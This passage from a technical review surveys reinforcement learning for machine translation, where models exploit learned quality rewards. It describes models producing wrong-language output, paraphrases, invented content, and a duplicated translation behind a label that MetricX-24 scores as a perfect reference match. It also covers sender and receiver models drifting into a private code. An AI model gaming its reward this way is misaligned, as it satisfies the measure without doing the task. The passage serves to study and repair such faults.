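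With the rule, average BLEURT finished above its starting value in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was NLLB on the high-resource languages with UniTE as the reward, which lost 0.7 points, and the researchers suspect errors that neither check detects. The NLLB model in the table gained more than six points with the rule, after losing 18 without it. The rule made little difference where RAFT had already worked well. For example, Llama-2 gained 11.0 BLEURT points on the low-resource languages without the rule and 10.9 with it. Rewards generally rose more slowly under RAFT+, and in one setting the reward fell while BLEURT rose.

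Professional translators compared the RAFT+ version of Llama-2 with the supervised model on translation between English and Chinese. They judged the RAFT+ translation better or equally good for 92.5% of sentences into Chinese and 87.3% into English. This is good evidence that training on a QE reward can produce translations that people like at least as well as the supervised model's. It is weaker evidence for the rule itself, because the translators did not compare RAFT+ with RAFT, and Llama-2 had improved on these languages without the rule.

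He et al. acknowledge that a translation of the right length and in the right language can still contain invented content. Language identification is also unreliable for languages with very little data, which are often the ones where developers most want to train without references.

### Copies, additions and false references

Metric developers have tried to remove such faults from the metric itself. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) listed bad outputs that MetricX often failed to recognise and made artificial examples of each. They tested how often the metric ranked a normal translation above a damaged one. The 2023 version did so only 58% of the time when the damaged translation lacked part of the text, and only 38% of the time when it was the normal translation written twice. Gulcehre and colleagues noticed the same weakness for repetition in their MetricX reward.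 The hybrid version of MetricX-24, which works with or without a reference, scored 96% and 99% on the same tests. Other changes to its training data were enough to achieve the repetition result without artificial examples of repetition.

The list also included empty outputs, gibberish, fluent but unrelated sentences and missing punctuation. It did not include translations into the wrong language, copies of the source or plausible additions. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used the repaired metric as a reference-free reward to train models with GRPO on text without translations, covering 1,016 language directions. Those three omissions were among the faults that the models learned to exploit.

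One of their test sentences, about the founder of the doorbell company Ring, was to be translated from English into Chinese. On MetricX's scale, where 0 is best and −25 worst, a Japanese translation scored −3.59, and a Chinese translation with an invented account of the company's business scored −3.70. An English paraphrase scored −0.66, which is less than the MQM penalty for one minor error. A paraphrase means almost the same as the source, so a metric that compares meaning without checking the language tends to penalise it very little. xCOMET, a later relative of COMET that also marks error spans, gave similarly high scores to a Korean translation and an English paraphrase of another sentence that should have been translated into Chinese.

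Another fault involved the hybrid metrics MetricX-24 and xCOMET, which learned from inputs that join the source, the translation and sometimes a reference into one text. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, began to write its translation, add a label meaning "Chinese translation", and then write the same translation again. It did this in every output, though larger models did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the fault to the metric treating the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly. MetricX-24 had passed the test for plain repetition, in which only a space separates the two copies, so adding the label was enough to get around the repair.

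For their main experiments, Liu and colleagues built a reward with three parts, which they call WALAR:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ r_{\text{QE}}(x,y) + 20\, r_{\text{align}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$r_{\text{QE}}$ is the MetricX score. To calculate $r_{\text{align}}$, a multilingual model turns every word of the source and the translation into a vector, and the method pairs words that match in both directions. Precision is the share of the translation's words that have a partner, recall is the share of the source's words that do, and the alignment score is their F1, or harmonic mean. If nine words of a ten-word source have partners, a ten-word translation scores 0.9. Padding the translation to twenty words without adding any matches halves precision to 0.45 and lowers the score to 0.6. Multiplied by 20, that drop is six points,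 which is more than the whole MetricX penalty in any of the Ring examples.

The team tested the parts on LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model adapted for translation. The BLEU and xCOMET columns below cover translation out of seven languages; translation into them followed the same pattern. spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words. The xCOMET score is set to zero for output in the wrong language.

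| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | near 0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| All three parts | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | | |

With MetricX alone, more than 90% of outputs were in the wrong language. The language check fixed most of this, but the metrics still conflicted, though less than before, with xCOMET five points above its starting value and BLEU three points below. Liu and colleagues attribute this to over-translation, meaning content that is not in the source. The outputs were much longer than the references, but they had been even longer before training, so length alone doesn't explain why BLEU fell. Adding word alignment brought the length close to the references and raised BLEU by almost six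 points, while xCOMET barely changed. A developer who relied on xCOMET would have preferred the reward without word alignment.

The six points of BLEU may not all have been real quality. Word alignment rewards translations in which each word has a counterpart, so it may favour literal wording over a freer translation that reads better. References are often literal too, so literal wording would also raise BLEU. The team also chose the weight of 20 because it gave the best BLEU on validation data, having decided that learned metrics were too easy to inflate. As they raised the weight from 0 to 20, BLEU improved from 12.9 to 19.7 while MetricX got slightly worse. At 25, all the metrics were worse than at 20.

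Other evidence suggests that the complete reward did improve the translations. LLaMAX's average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that the team used as a judge, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100 across more than 1,400 language directions. These ratings also counted wrong-language outputs as zero, but the share of such outputs fell by only about three percentage points, which explains at most about three of the ten points gained.

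Native speakers compared translations from before and after training in two language pairs. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model for 42% of sentences and the original for 24%, and rated 34% as ties. From English to Kannada, they preferred the trained model for 51% and the original for 10%, with 39% ties. Like the translators in He and colleagues' study, they compared the repaired training with no training, so their ratings don't show how much each part of the reward contributed.

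The repair also created a new way to score well. A word copied from the source aligns perfectly with the original, and training led to sentences that mixed two languages. The language identifier often missed these mixtures, so the team added a second program that finds and masks foreign passages before calculating the alignment. Even so, 4.4% of the final outputs were in the wrong language, and the reward still relies on learned models to estimate quality, match words and identify languages.

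### Numbers and names

The errors described so far change a translation's language, its length or most of its content. A single wrong digit changes very little text but can matter more to the reader. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for such errors without training the translation model. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence, working between German and English, and used MBR decoding to choose among them with several metrics in turn.

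In one case, a German sentence said that a musician called Green left his band in 1970. COMET chose a translation with the year 1980, and chrF++ chose one with the right year. COMET also chose translations that misspelled names, even though most of the samples had the numbers and names right. The team checked every apparent number error by hand:

| Metric used to choose | Share of numbers wrong |
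|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET trained on direct assessments | 7.2% |
| COMET trained on MQM | 16.6% |

Researchers measured the fault directly by making small changes to correct translations and recording how far the COMET score fell. Replacing a number lowered the score by 0.04 to 0.06 points, while replacing an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.32 to 0.35. The gap remained when they compared the translations with human references instead of samples. BLEU and chrF were more sensitive to changes in numbers and names than in nouns.

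The hotel review and the padded whisky heading scored higher than good translations, whereas COMET does penalise a wrong number, but too lightly. Training on COMET would therefore not directly reward wrong numbers, but a slightly better-scoring phrase elsewhere in the sentence could outweigh the penalty for one. Amrhein and Sennrich found fewer number errors in ordinary beam-search output than in any of the metric-selected translations, so the risk is probably greatest when training samples widely. Their experiment tested only selection, so it doesn't show how fast such errors would accumulate in a model trained on COMET.

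Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair COMET by retraining it with about 61,000 artificial examples, roughly a tenth of the training data, in which they altered numbers and names and lowered the ratings. The largest penalty helped most. Agreement between numbers in the source and the chosen translation rose from 90.3% to 92.7% for German to English and from 89.1% to 90.2% for English to German. Choosing by BLEU still gave better agreement in both directions, at 93.9% and 91.4%, while chrF++ beat the retrained COMET only for English to German. The retrained COMET remained especially weak on single changed digits. They suspect that the encoder learns nearly the same vector for different numbers during its original training, which later fine-tuning can't easily undo.

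Later metrics have improved on some small errors but not all. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, altered machine translations of classical texts one feature at a time and had experts check the changes. MetricX-24 was the most sensitive metric overall and did well on changed pronouns and missing subjects or objects. It also responded to wrong words, such as "pigeon" for "crow", where COMET-22 did poorly. No metric reliably detected changes to tense or to titles, such as "king" for "duke". MetricX-24 also failed to penalise output in modern Chinese when the task was translation into English, even with an English reference.

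Quinjica and colleagues standardised the score differences within each metric, which normally means subtracting that metric's average difference. A negative result may then mean only that the metric penalised an error less than others, not that it scored the faulty translation above the original. The ranking of errors within each metric is therefore more reliable than the claim that some errors raised the score. For wrong-language output, the examples from Liu and colleagues independently support the finding.

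Their tests did not include altered numbers. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) cites work by Avramidis and Macketanz on German and English in which strong metrics still had trouble with names, dates and units of measurement, so there is little sign that newer metrics have solved the problem.

A rule could catch many number errors without retraining the metric. Amrhein and Sennrich found such errors by matching the numbers in the source and the translation. Their check wrongly flagged about 3% of numbers, for example where "3 pm" had correctly become "15:00". A penalty based on this check could work like the length and language rules in RAFT+, but neither He and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues included one in their rewards.

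## What training on the model's own fresh outputs adds

A fault in a metric does little harm as long as the translation model rarely produces outputs that exploit it. Online training can make such outputs more common, because each update changes which translations the model produces, and the model then learns from those translations.

### The feedback loop

In each round of online training, the current model writes several translations of each sentence, the reward function scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The updated model then writes the next round's translations, so an error that became more probable in one round appears more often in the next and becomes more probable still.

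In the simplified calculation for He and colleagues' best-of-eight selection, a fault that always wins spreads from 0.1% of outputs to 98% in four rounds. This happens only because the model writes new translations after every round. If it kept training on its first eight translations of each sentence, fewer than 1% of sentences would have a faulty translation to select, however long training lasted. With 100 translations per sentence, as in ReST, about 10% would. The model might generalise from those examples, but it would get no new ones.

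Training on fresh outputs lets the reward correct mistakes that the model is making now, including mistakes it didn't make at the start. This is also risky, because the reward was learned from a fixed set of texts, and as the model changes, its outputs resemble those texts less and less.

### Online and offline training at equal KL divergence

Over-optimisation can occur without training on fresh samples. Gao and colleagues found it in best-of-n selection, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports it for three offline methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

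Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of sampling. They worked on summarisation and chatbot answers, not translation. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judges and relabelled the answer pairs in four public datasets. The offline runs learned directly from these pairs. For the online runs, the team first trained a smaller proxy on the same pairs, and the proxy then judged new answers from the current model. Both kinds of run minimised the same loss:

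$$L(\theta) = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)} - c\right)^2$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Training raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, compared with the starting model, until the difference reaches the margin $c$.

In both online and offline runs, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At equal divergence, the online runs generally did better, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on two of them. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because the team tried several learning rates, penalties and run lengths for it but only one setting for online training.

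To find the cause, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on the same pairs in random order. This hardly improved on ordinary offline training except on one dataset, so a wider variety of data wasn't the explanation. Pairs written by the finished online model barely helped either, even though its answers were much better, but pairs close to what the starting model would write did help. Online training's advantage therefore seems to come from feedback on outputs that the model is currently likely to produce.

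As training went on, the proxy agreed less and less with the large preference model on the pairs that the online model was producing, which partly explains why the online runs over-optimised too.

These results are consistent with the 2023 translation experiment, in which online training did much worse than ReST. Gulcehre and colleagues did not match the two methods for KL divergence, so their PPO model may have moved further from its starting model. An online method can be more efficient at every KL distance and still end up worse if training isn't stopped in time.

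### A reward model that fell behind

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model became unreliable as the translation model it was training changed. They wanted to translate colloquial Chinese subtitles into English. GPT-4o wrote a strong translation of each passage, and Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, the model being trained, wrote a weak one. A reward model with 72 billion parameters learned to tell the two apart with 99.5% accuracy, and the team then trained Qwen on its scores using GRPO.

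The reward rose steadily and the translations kept a normal length, but GPT-4o's ratings of them rose and then fell. The model did worse than one that had simply imitated GPT-4o's translations, and it began to "translate" things that nobody in the video had said. According to the researchers, the reward model could not judge what later versions of Qwen wrote because its only examples of weak translations came from the initial version.

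The 99.5% accuracy may have been a warning sign, because a classifier can tell two language models' outputs apart by phrasing or other consistent differences without judging translation quality. GRPO requires the harder task of ranking several translations from the same model.

RIVAL retrains the reward model and the translation model in turn. Its objective, subject to a limit on KL divergence, is

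$$\min_{r}\ \max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y_\pi)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y_{\text{strong}})\right]$$

where $y_\pi$ is the model's translation and $y_{\text{strong}}$ is GPT-4o's. With the reward model fixed, GRPO raises the scores of the model's translations. Then the translation model stays fixed while the reward model learns to score GPT-4o's translations above the newest ones. The team also mixes in outputs from earlier rounds, to keep the training data varied.

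The first round below amounts to ordinary training against a fixed reward model. The ratings average GPT-4o's scores for accuracy, completeness, coherence and style.

| Subtitles, Chinese to English | GPT-4o rating | Accuracy alone | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.13 | 2.52 | 64.0 |
| Supervised training | 3.46 | 2.97 | 65.9 |
| RIVAL, round 1 | 3.26 | 2.69 | 65.2 |
| RIVAL, round 2 | 3.68 | 3.28 | 66.3 |
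| RIVAL, round 3 | 3.53 | 3.06 | 66.5 |

Retraining the reward model once raised the rating well above that of supervised training. In the third round, the CometKiwi score rose again but the rating fell, so retraining only delayed over-optimisation. The ratings are also biased, since GPT-4o both produced them and wrote the translations that the model learned to match. It rated its own translations at almost exactly 4.00, so some of the improvement may come from the model's output resembling GPT-4o's.

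To make training more stable, Li and colleagues gave the reward model a second output, which predicts a translation's BLEU score without seeing the reference. They tested this version on WMT data, not on subtitles.

| WMT | English–Chinese: BLEU | English–Chinese: CometKiwi | Chinese–English: BLEU | Chinese–English: CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5 | 65.4 | 25.6 | 68.6 |
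| Supervised training | 38.8 | 71.4 | 32.2 | 71.9 |
| Preference only, round 1 | 33.3 | 69.6 | 28.3 | 69.9 |
| Preference only, round 3 | 30.1 | 71.9 | 26.7 | 73.3 |
| With predicted BLEU, round 1 | 34.8 | 69.1 | 29.5 | 70.2 |
| With predicted BLEU, round 3 | 39.4 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 73.6 |

With the preference reward alone, BLEU rose in the first round and then fell, while CometKiwi kept rising. With predicted BLEU added to the reward, both rose, and CometKiwi finished slightly higher than without it. The model could therefore improve on CometKiwi without losing BLEU. This doesn't show that the low-BLEU translations were worse, since nobody rated them.

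This training on Chinese and English seems to have done real damage to English–German translation, where the model with both rewards lost 2.0 points of BLEU and 2.8 of CometKiwi. A change of wording could explain the drop in BLEU, but probably not the drop in CometKiwi. Supervised training caused larger drops, of 5.1 and 3.7 points respectively.

### When one reward drowns out another

Adding a second reward is a common repair, but the two have to share each update. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how GRPO divides the influence between them. GRPO adds the rewards, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In a large group, the correlation between reward $R_i$ and the resulting advantage $A$ is

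$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma_i\, \sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the total. Suppose that two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total then has a standard deviation of about 5.1, and the advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with the more variable reward and only 0.20 with the other. Dividing by the total's spread shrinks both contributions equally, so it doesn't restore the balance.

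MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately and adds them afterwards:

$$A^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{i} \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

Both correlations in the example become 0.71.

The team trained models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into readable Japanese or Chinese, using BLEURT and a readability score as rewards. The readability score varied more from one translation to the next than the BLEURT score did. The Japanese readability score penalises difficult Japanese words, and one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to avoid them by writing in English. One source sentence said that technology had changed people's lives and that many now worked from home. Llama produced a simpler English version that left out working from home, and it scored 0.99 for readability.

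The same model also stopped writing Chinese. All figures in this table are for Llama. A win rate is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred a version to the starting model, and "penalty" means that the readability reward penalised any output in another language.

| Llama, English to Chinese | Not in Chinese: no penalty | Not in Chinese: penalty | Win rate: no penalty | Win rate: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
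| Before training | 14.7% | 14.7% | 50% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

Either repair worked almost as well as both together, because the collapse required both a readability score that favoured the wrong language and an update that depended mostly on that score. In the Japanese task, fixing each reward's scale in advance from older data also prevented the problem. The rewards therefore seem to need a sensible scale, but not necessarily one set by normalising within each group.

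BLEURT was part of the reward in the collapsed Chinese run, yet it fell from 0.69 to 0.62. The total reward can rise while one component falls, so developers need to log each component separately. A lower BLEURT score wasn't always a bad sign. GRPO lowered it from 0.66 to 0.62 for Sarashina, a Japanese language model, but GPT-4o-mini still preferred the new translations 66% of the time, apparently because they were easier to read. No human raters checked either judgement.

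Sampling more translations per sentence made the imbalance worse under GRPO. As the group grew from two to six translations, Sarashina's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its BLEURT score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. Under MO-GRPO, both scores stayed almost the same.

### An earlier dispute about whether the reward mattered

Some researchers have doubted that translation models learn anything from their reward. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) reports that training with a reward based on BLEU raised a German–English model's BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73, while training with a constant reward, which treats every output as equally good, raised it to 30.72.

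With a constant reward, the expected gradient is zero, but each update still makes the sampled word more probable. The model mostly samples already probable words, and in practice it draws only a few samples in each context, so its distribution tends to become sharper. Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect. In their simulations, the best word became the most probable within 100,000 updates only if it had started as the second most probable. When their real model didn't rank the correct word first, it ranked that word fourth or lower about half the time.

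Heidelberg University's *RL in NMT*, a blog post about a 2018 study, had already noted that reinforcement learning added little to well-tuned models. The large gains in the literature came from adapting a model to a new kind of text. Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested both situations. On familiar text, their best method gained only about half a point of BLEU, which makes it hard to tell whether a real reward works better than a constant one. On new text, only informative rewards helped, although the constant reward sharpened the distribution more than any other variant. The BLEU of the model trained with the constant reward was identical to the starting model's in every run, so the team's checkpoint selection may have returned the starting model. They also found that sampling at a higher temperature moved more correct words up from the lowest ranks.

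Sharpening may therefore explain some of the small gain in reward in the 2023 PPO run, but it can't easily explain the fall in BLEU, because a moderately sharper model usually scores higher on BLEU. The original doubt doesn't apply to the model that gave a hotel review as its translation of more than a third of a test set, since that model had clearly learned from its reward.

### Online runs that raised several metrics

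With COMET-QE as the reward, the word-overlap metrics and COMET rose in all four of Ramos and colleagues' main comparisons, where the large noisy datasets had been filtered for quality. BLEURT, the only learned metric they used from outside the COMET family, stayed level in two comparisons and fell by 0.1 and 0.4 points in the others, although they report that reinforcement learning improved every type of metric. The drift was therefore slight and in the opposite direction to the 2023 result, with BLEU rising while an unrelated learned metric stayed level or fell slightly.

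Their training also raised the reward only modestly. On the filtered English–German data, PPO raised COMET-QE by 2.7 points, whereas picking the best of 100 candidates raised it by 11.8 and cut BLEU from 35.45 to 31.46. BLEU might also have fallen under PPO if the reward had risen that much.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues raised chrF++ in all 13 of their languages with a reward that averages CometKiwi and LaBSE. LaBSE measures how close two sentences in different languages lie in a shared vector space. The team also asked people to compare 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages. For Traditional Chinese, where chrF++ had risen by 3.94, people preferred the trained model for 68% of pairs and the original for 8%. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where chrF++ had risen by 0.4 to 2.0, they had no significant preference. The original model often confuses Traditional with Simplified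 Chinese, so people may have preferred the trained model partly because it used the right script more often.

The researchers interpreted a fall in the larger model's COMET-22 score on Yoruba as reward hacking. The smaller model's COMET-22 score fell more on Belarusian, by 0.008, while its chrF++ score rose by 0.55.

### Penalties, stopping and the starting model

The KL penalty doesn't distinguish the successful runs from the failures. Li and colleagues included one in their training objective, as did Ichihara and colleagues, and both groups' models still exploited the reward. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues varied the penalty's strength from zero to 0.05. This made almost no difference for Basque, and Traditional Chinese scored highest without a penalty, at 19.20 chrF++ compared with 18.59 to 18.97 with one.

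Those figures are the best scores that each run reached, so a later decline wouldn't appear in them. Keeping the best checkpoint is already a form of early stopping, and in the experiments of Gao and colleagues the penalty worked much like early stopping too. A penalty therefore probably adds little when someone is watching a reliable score and the trainable part of the model is small. It might still help in a long run that nobody checks.

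A drawback of early stopping is that it needs a measure other than the reward. Tibetan collapsed in the longer run but not under a schedule of 3,000 updates on different text. Detecting the collapse required reference translations for a small development set, even though the training used none. Stopping when chrF++ falls would prevent a collapse, but it would also cut short a run that was moving towards good paraphrases.

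A second condition is how often the starting model already makes the error that the reward favours. Before training, Llama wrote 14.7% of its outputs in a language other than Chinese, so training had many such outputs to reinforce. Qwen, trained with the same two rewards, lost only 0.02 on BLEURT and slightly improved its win rate. The model that reached 92% wrong-language output in Liu and colleagues' experiments had started at 7.7%. But a good starting model isn't enough to prevent collapse. The worst collapses that He and colleagues reported began from an NLLB model the same size as the larger one that Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained safely, though the two studies used different rewards, languages and training methods.

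General translation quality at the start seems to matter less. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' own statistics don't support their conclusion that gains were largest where the original model was weakest. When they excluded Traditional Chinese, the rank correlation between starting score and gain was 0.67 for the larger model, so languages that started stronger tended to gain more. The smaller model's results give a correlation of about −0.3 with the same exclusion.

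The successful runs also used rewards with known faults, since COMET-QE and CometKiwi can both overrate translations in the wrong language. But these runs limited how far the model could change. Ramos and colleagues trained only on beam-search outputs, and Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained small added matrices for a short time. These limits are the most plausible explanation for the runs' success, but neither team tested this by removing its limit.

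### Rewards in production systems

Developers of production systems now combine several reward signals. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes training the first model in the series using GRPO, with a reward that includes xCOMET, ratings from a large language model, and a measure of how many key terms a translation shares with the reference. The team also added a repetition penalty because outputs tended to become repetitive late in training, which threatened to make training collapse.

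For the next version, Tencent's *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) replaces the single overall rating with a rubric. A language model scores each translation for accuracy, fluency, consistency, cultural appropriateness and readability, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. This makes it easier to see which quality is falling, but a dimension whose scores vary widely can dominate the sum regardless of its assigned weight, which is the problem MO-GRPO addresses.

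Neither report isolates what the reward contributed. Tencent evaluates its models with xCOMET and CometKiwi, and it had used xCOMET to train the first model. On the WMT 2025 test, that model led Gemini 3.0 Pro by 0.052 on xCOMET and by 0.018 on CometKiwi, as expected if part of the xCOMET lead came from optimising the metric. Tencent also had experts rate translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 4. The smaller of the two new models averaged 2.74, just ahead of Microsoft's translator at 2.69, but the experts did not rate its version from before reinforcement learning.

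## Rewards based on whether a second model can use the translation

In most of the experiments so far, the reward was an estimate of translation quality, and training did damage where the estimate was wrong. Another way to score a translation is to give it to a second model and measure how well that model does its own task with it. This reward can be exact, because it measures the second model's actual result instead of predicting a person's judgment. Even then, if both models keep training, they can settle on a private code that serves the task but is no longer good language, a problem known as *language drift*.

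### The French–English–German game

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a translation game to measure this drift. A sender translates French into English, and a receiver translates the sender's English into German. Both started as ordinary translation models trained on TED talks. The team then trained them together on a set of about 30,000 image captions available in all three languages. The receiver learned to produce the reference German from whatever the sender wrote, and the sender learned by policy gradient with the reward

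$$R = \log p_B(z \mid y)$$

where $y$ is the sender's English message, $z$ is the reference German caption and $p_B$ is the receiver's probability. The English captions played no part in this training, so the team could use them to check whether the messages were still English.

At first the messages became extremely long, because the sender was not rewarded for stopping and kept repeating the same word. Long messages automatically score low on BLEU, so the team capped each one at the length of its French source. These are the results with the cap. The language-model and image rewards are explained below.

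| Training on captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with language-model reward | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, with language-model and image rewards | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Training both models raised German BLEU by 8 points and lowered English BLEU by nearly 15. Training the receiver alone achieved about three-quarters of the German gain without changing the English. Training the sender as well added only 2.1 points of German BLEU and reduced the English score by more than half.

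The loss of BLEU reflected real errors in the English, not harmless rewording. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several more times. The receiver turned this into good, nearly correct German about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. Another example is a sender that used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development captions whose English reference contained "child", though nothing in the training data connected the two words.

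The sender also dropped many function words. It produced "to" in 22% of the places where the reference had it, compared with 62% for a sender trained with both extra rewards. The gap was much smaller for nouns, at 38% against 43%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the receiver mainly needs the content words, so the reward does little to encourage grammatical output.

### Why the reward doesn't keep the messages in English

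Suppose that the sender replaces every English word with a different one according to a fixed code $\sigma$, and that the receiver $B'$ has learned to undo the code. Then

$$p_{B'}(z \mid \sigma(y)) = p_B(z \mid y)$$

so the coded message earns exactly the same reward as the English one. The reward can't distinguish English from any other code that both models know. The messages begin as English only because both models learned English beforehand.

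An occasional error can then become frequent. If the sender sometimes writes "punk" for "child", the receiver learns to translate "punk" as the German for "child", which raises the reward for writing it again. Lee and colleagues didn't trace how "punk" took hold, but this is the most likely explanation. Unlike a fixed learned metric, a receiver that keeps training adapts to the sender's mistakes and gets better at reading bad English. The covariance between the reward and the quality of the English therefore shrinks as training continues.

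This reward is the actual probability that the receiver assigns to the reference, so it has no error of the kind found in BLEURT or MetricX. Even a reward that judged the German perfectly would not have constrained the English any more than this one did.

### Adding rewards for fluency and meaning

Lee and colleagues tried two additions to the sender's reward. One was the probability that an English language model gave to the message. English BLEU recovered from 12.38 to 25.05 when that model was trained on image captions, but only to 21.63 when it was trained on Wikipedia text.

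A language model rewards any plausible English, whether or not it matches the French. Senders trained with this reward overused common words and quotation marks, and in the example about the old man, the message left out the colour of his jacket. To address meaning, the second addition used a model that matches captions to pictures to score how well the message fitted the image. This image reward had little effect without the language model, but combined with the caption-trained language model, it raised English BLEU to 26.24, slightly below the starting score.

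The evidence for the image reward is weaker than the paper implies. With the caption-trained language model, the image reward added 1.2 points of English BLEU, but repeated runs without it had a standard deviation of 1.4. The team reports the difference was statistically significant, but the test compared one run of each method, so it doesn't account for variation between runs. The larger effect of the language model is much harder to attribute to chance.

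All the additions also raised German BLEU. The private code was therefore not the best way to do the task, even though the two models had developed it by training only on that task. Lee and colleagues argue that the extra rewards narrow the range of codes the models have to search, which makes it easier to find one that works well.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried to remove drift without an extra reward. Each cycle of their method begins by copying a student sender and a student receiver to create a teacher pair. The teachers train together on the game for a limited time. The teacher sender then translates French captions into English, and the student sender learns to imitate these translations through supervised training. Finally, the student receiver learns to read the updated student sender's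 English while that sender stays fixed. The updated students begin the next cycle.

The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve. A learner who hears only a limited number of examples learns regular patterns more easily than irregular ones, so the teacher's quirks should tend to disappear when the student imitates it. In most cycles, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's, which fits this prediction.

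Lu and colleagues used the same French–English–German game but trained the sender with an approximate gradient passed back from the receiver instead of policy gradient. Ordinary joint training raised German BLEU by 11.3 points from 15.7 and lowered English BLEU by 10.2 from 29.4. Seeded iterated learning raised German BLEU by 12.6 and kept the English score at its starting level. The English became more fluent but not more accurate. A model picking the right image out of 20 did no better with the new messages than with the old ones.

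A simpler remedy is to keep mixing in supervised training on the original French–English pairs. With a small weight on that training, German BLEU rose by 11.8 points but the English still drifted. Larger weights stopped the drift, and English BLEU finished 1.2 points above the result for seeded iterated learning, but German BLEU was 0.9 to 3.6 points lower.

The team also stopped the cycles after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 updates and went back to ordinary joint training. Each time, English BLEU immediately began to fall steeply while German BLEU kept rising. An unlucky start is therefore not the only cause of drift, since a model that has produced good English for 60,000 updates can still begin to drift.

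### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, return the sender to an earlier state at intervals. Alongside the sender's weights $\theta$, they keep a running average $\bar\theta$, which starts at the weights of the starting model, $\theta_0$. After every update,

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta + \eta\,\bar\theta$$

with $\eta = 0.99$. Every 23,000 updates, the sender takes the averaged weights, and the average goes back to $\theta_0$. The aim is to undo much of the drift without losing all the progress on the task, as a full reset to the starting model would.

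They compared the methods on the game with a newer type of network, a transformer. The scores are averages over five runs of 50,000 updates:

| Method | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Sender fixed | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| Policy gradient alone | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| With KL penalty | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| With supervised training mixed in | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| With seeded iterated learning | 27.3 | 28.2 |
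| With Elastic Reset | 36.3 | 32.9 |

Elastic Reset kept all of the starting English score and scored only 0.3 points lower on German than policy gradient alone. The KL penalty, which here compared the sender with an English language model, recovered little more than one point of the English score.

The final scores slightly overstate the method's performance because they were measured soon after the last reset, at 46,000 updates. But Noukhovitch and colleagues also compared the best English score at each level of German score across the whole run, and Elastic Reset scored higher at every level it reached.

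It is less clear why the reset works. With $\eta = 0.99$, the starting model's share of the average halves every 69 updates, so almost none of it should remain after 23,000 updates. Yet the first reset restored much of the lost English. Averaging the weights of recent versions may itself repair some of the damage, or the team may have updated the average less often than the paper describes.

Seeded iterated learning did worse here than policy gradient alone in both languages, despite extensive tuning and advice from its inventors. The 2020 experiment used different networks and a different training method for the sender, so this doesn't refute its result, but it suggests that seeded iterated learning is sensitive to the setup. Elastic Reset's advantage was smaller outside the game. When the team trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, Elastic Reset scored 0.611 for sentiment against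 0.596 for PPO and fit real reviews slightly better, but both differences were within the variation between runs.

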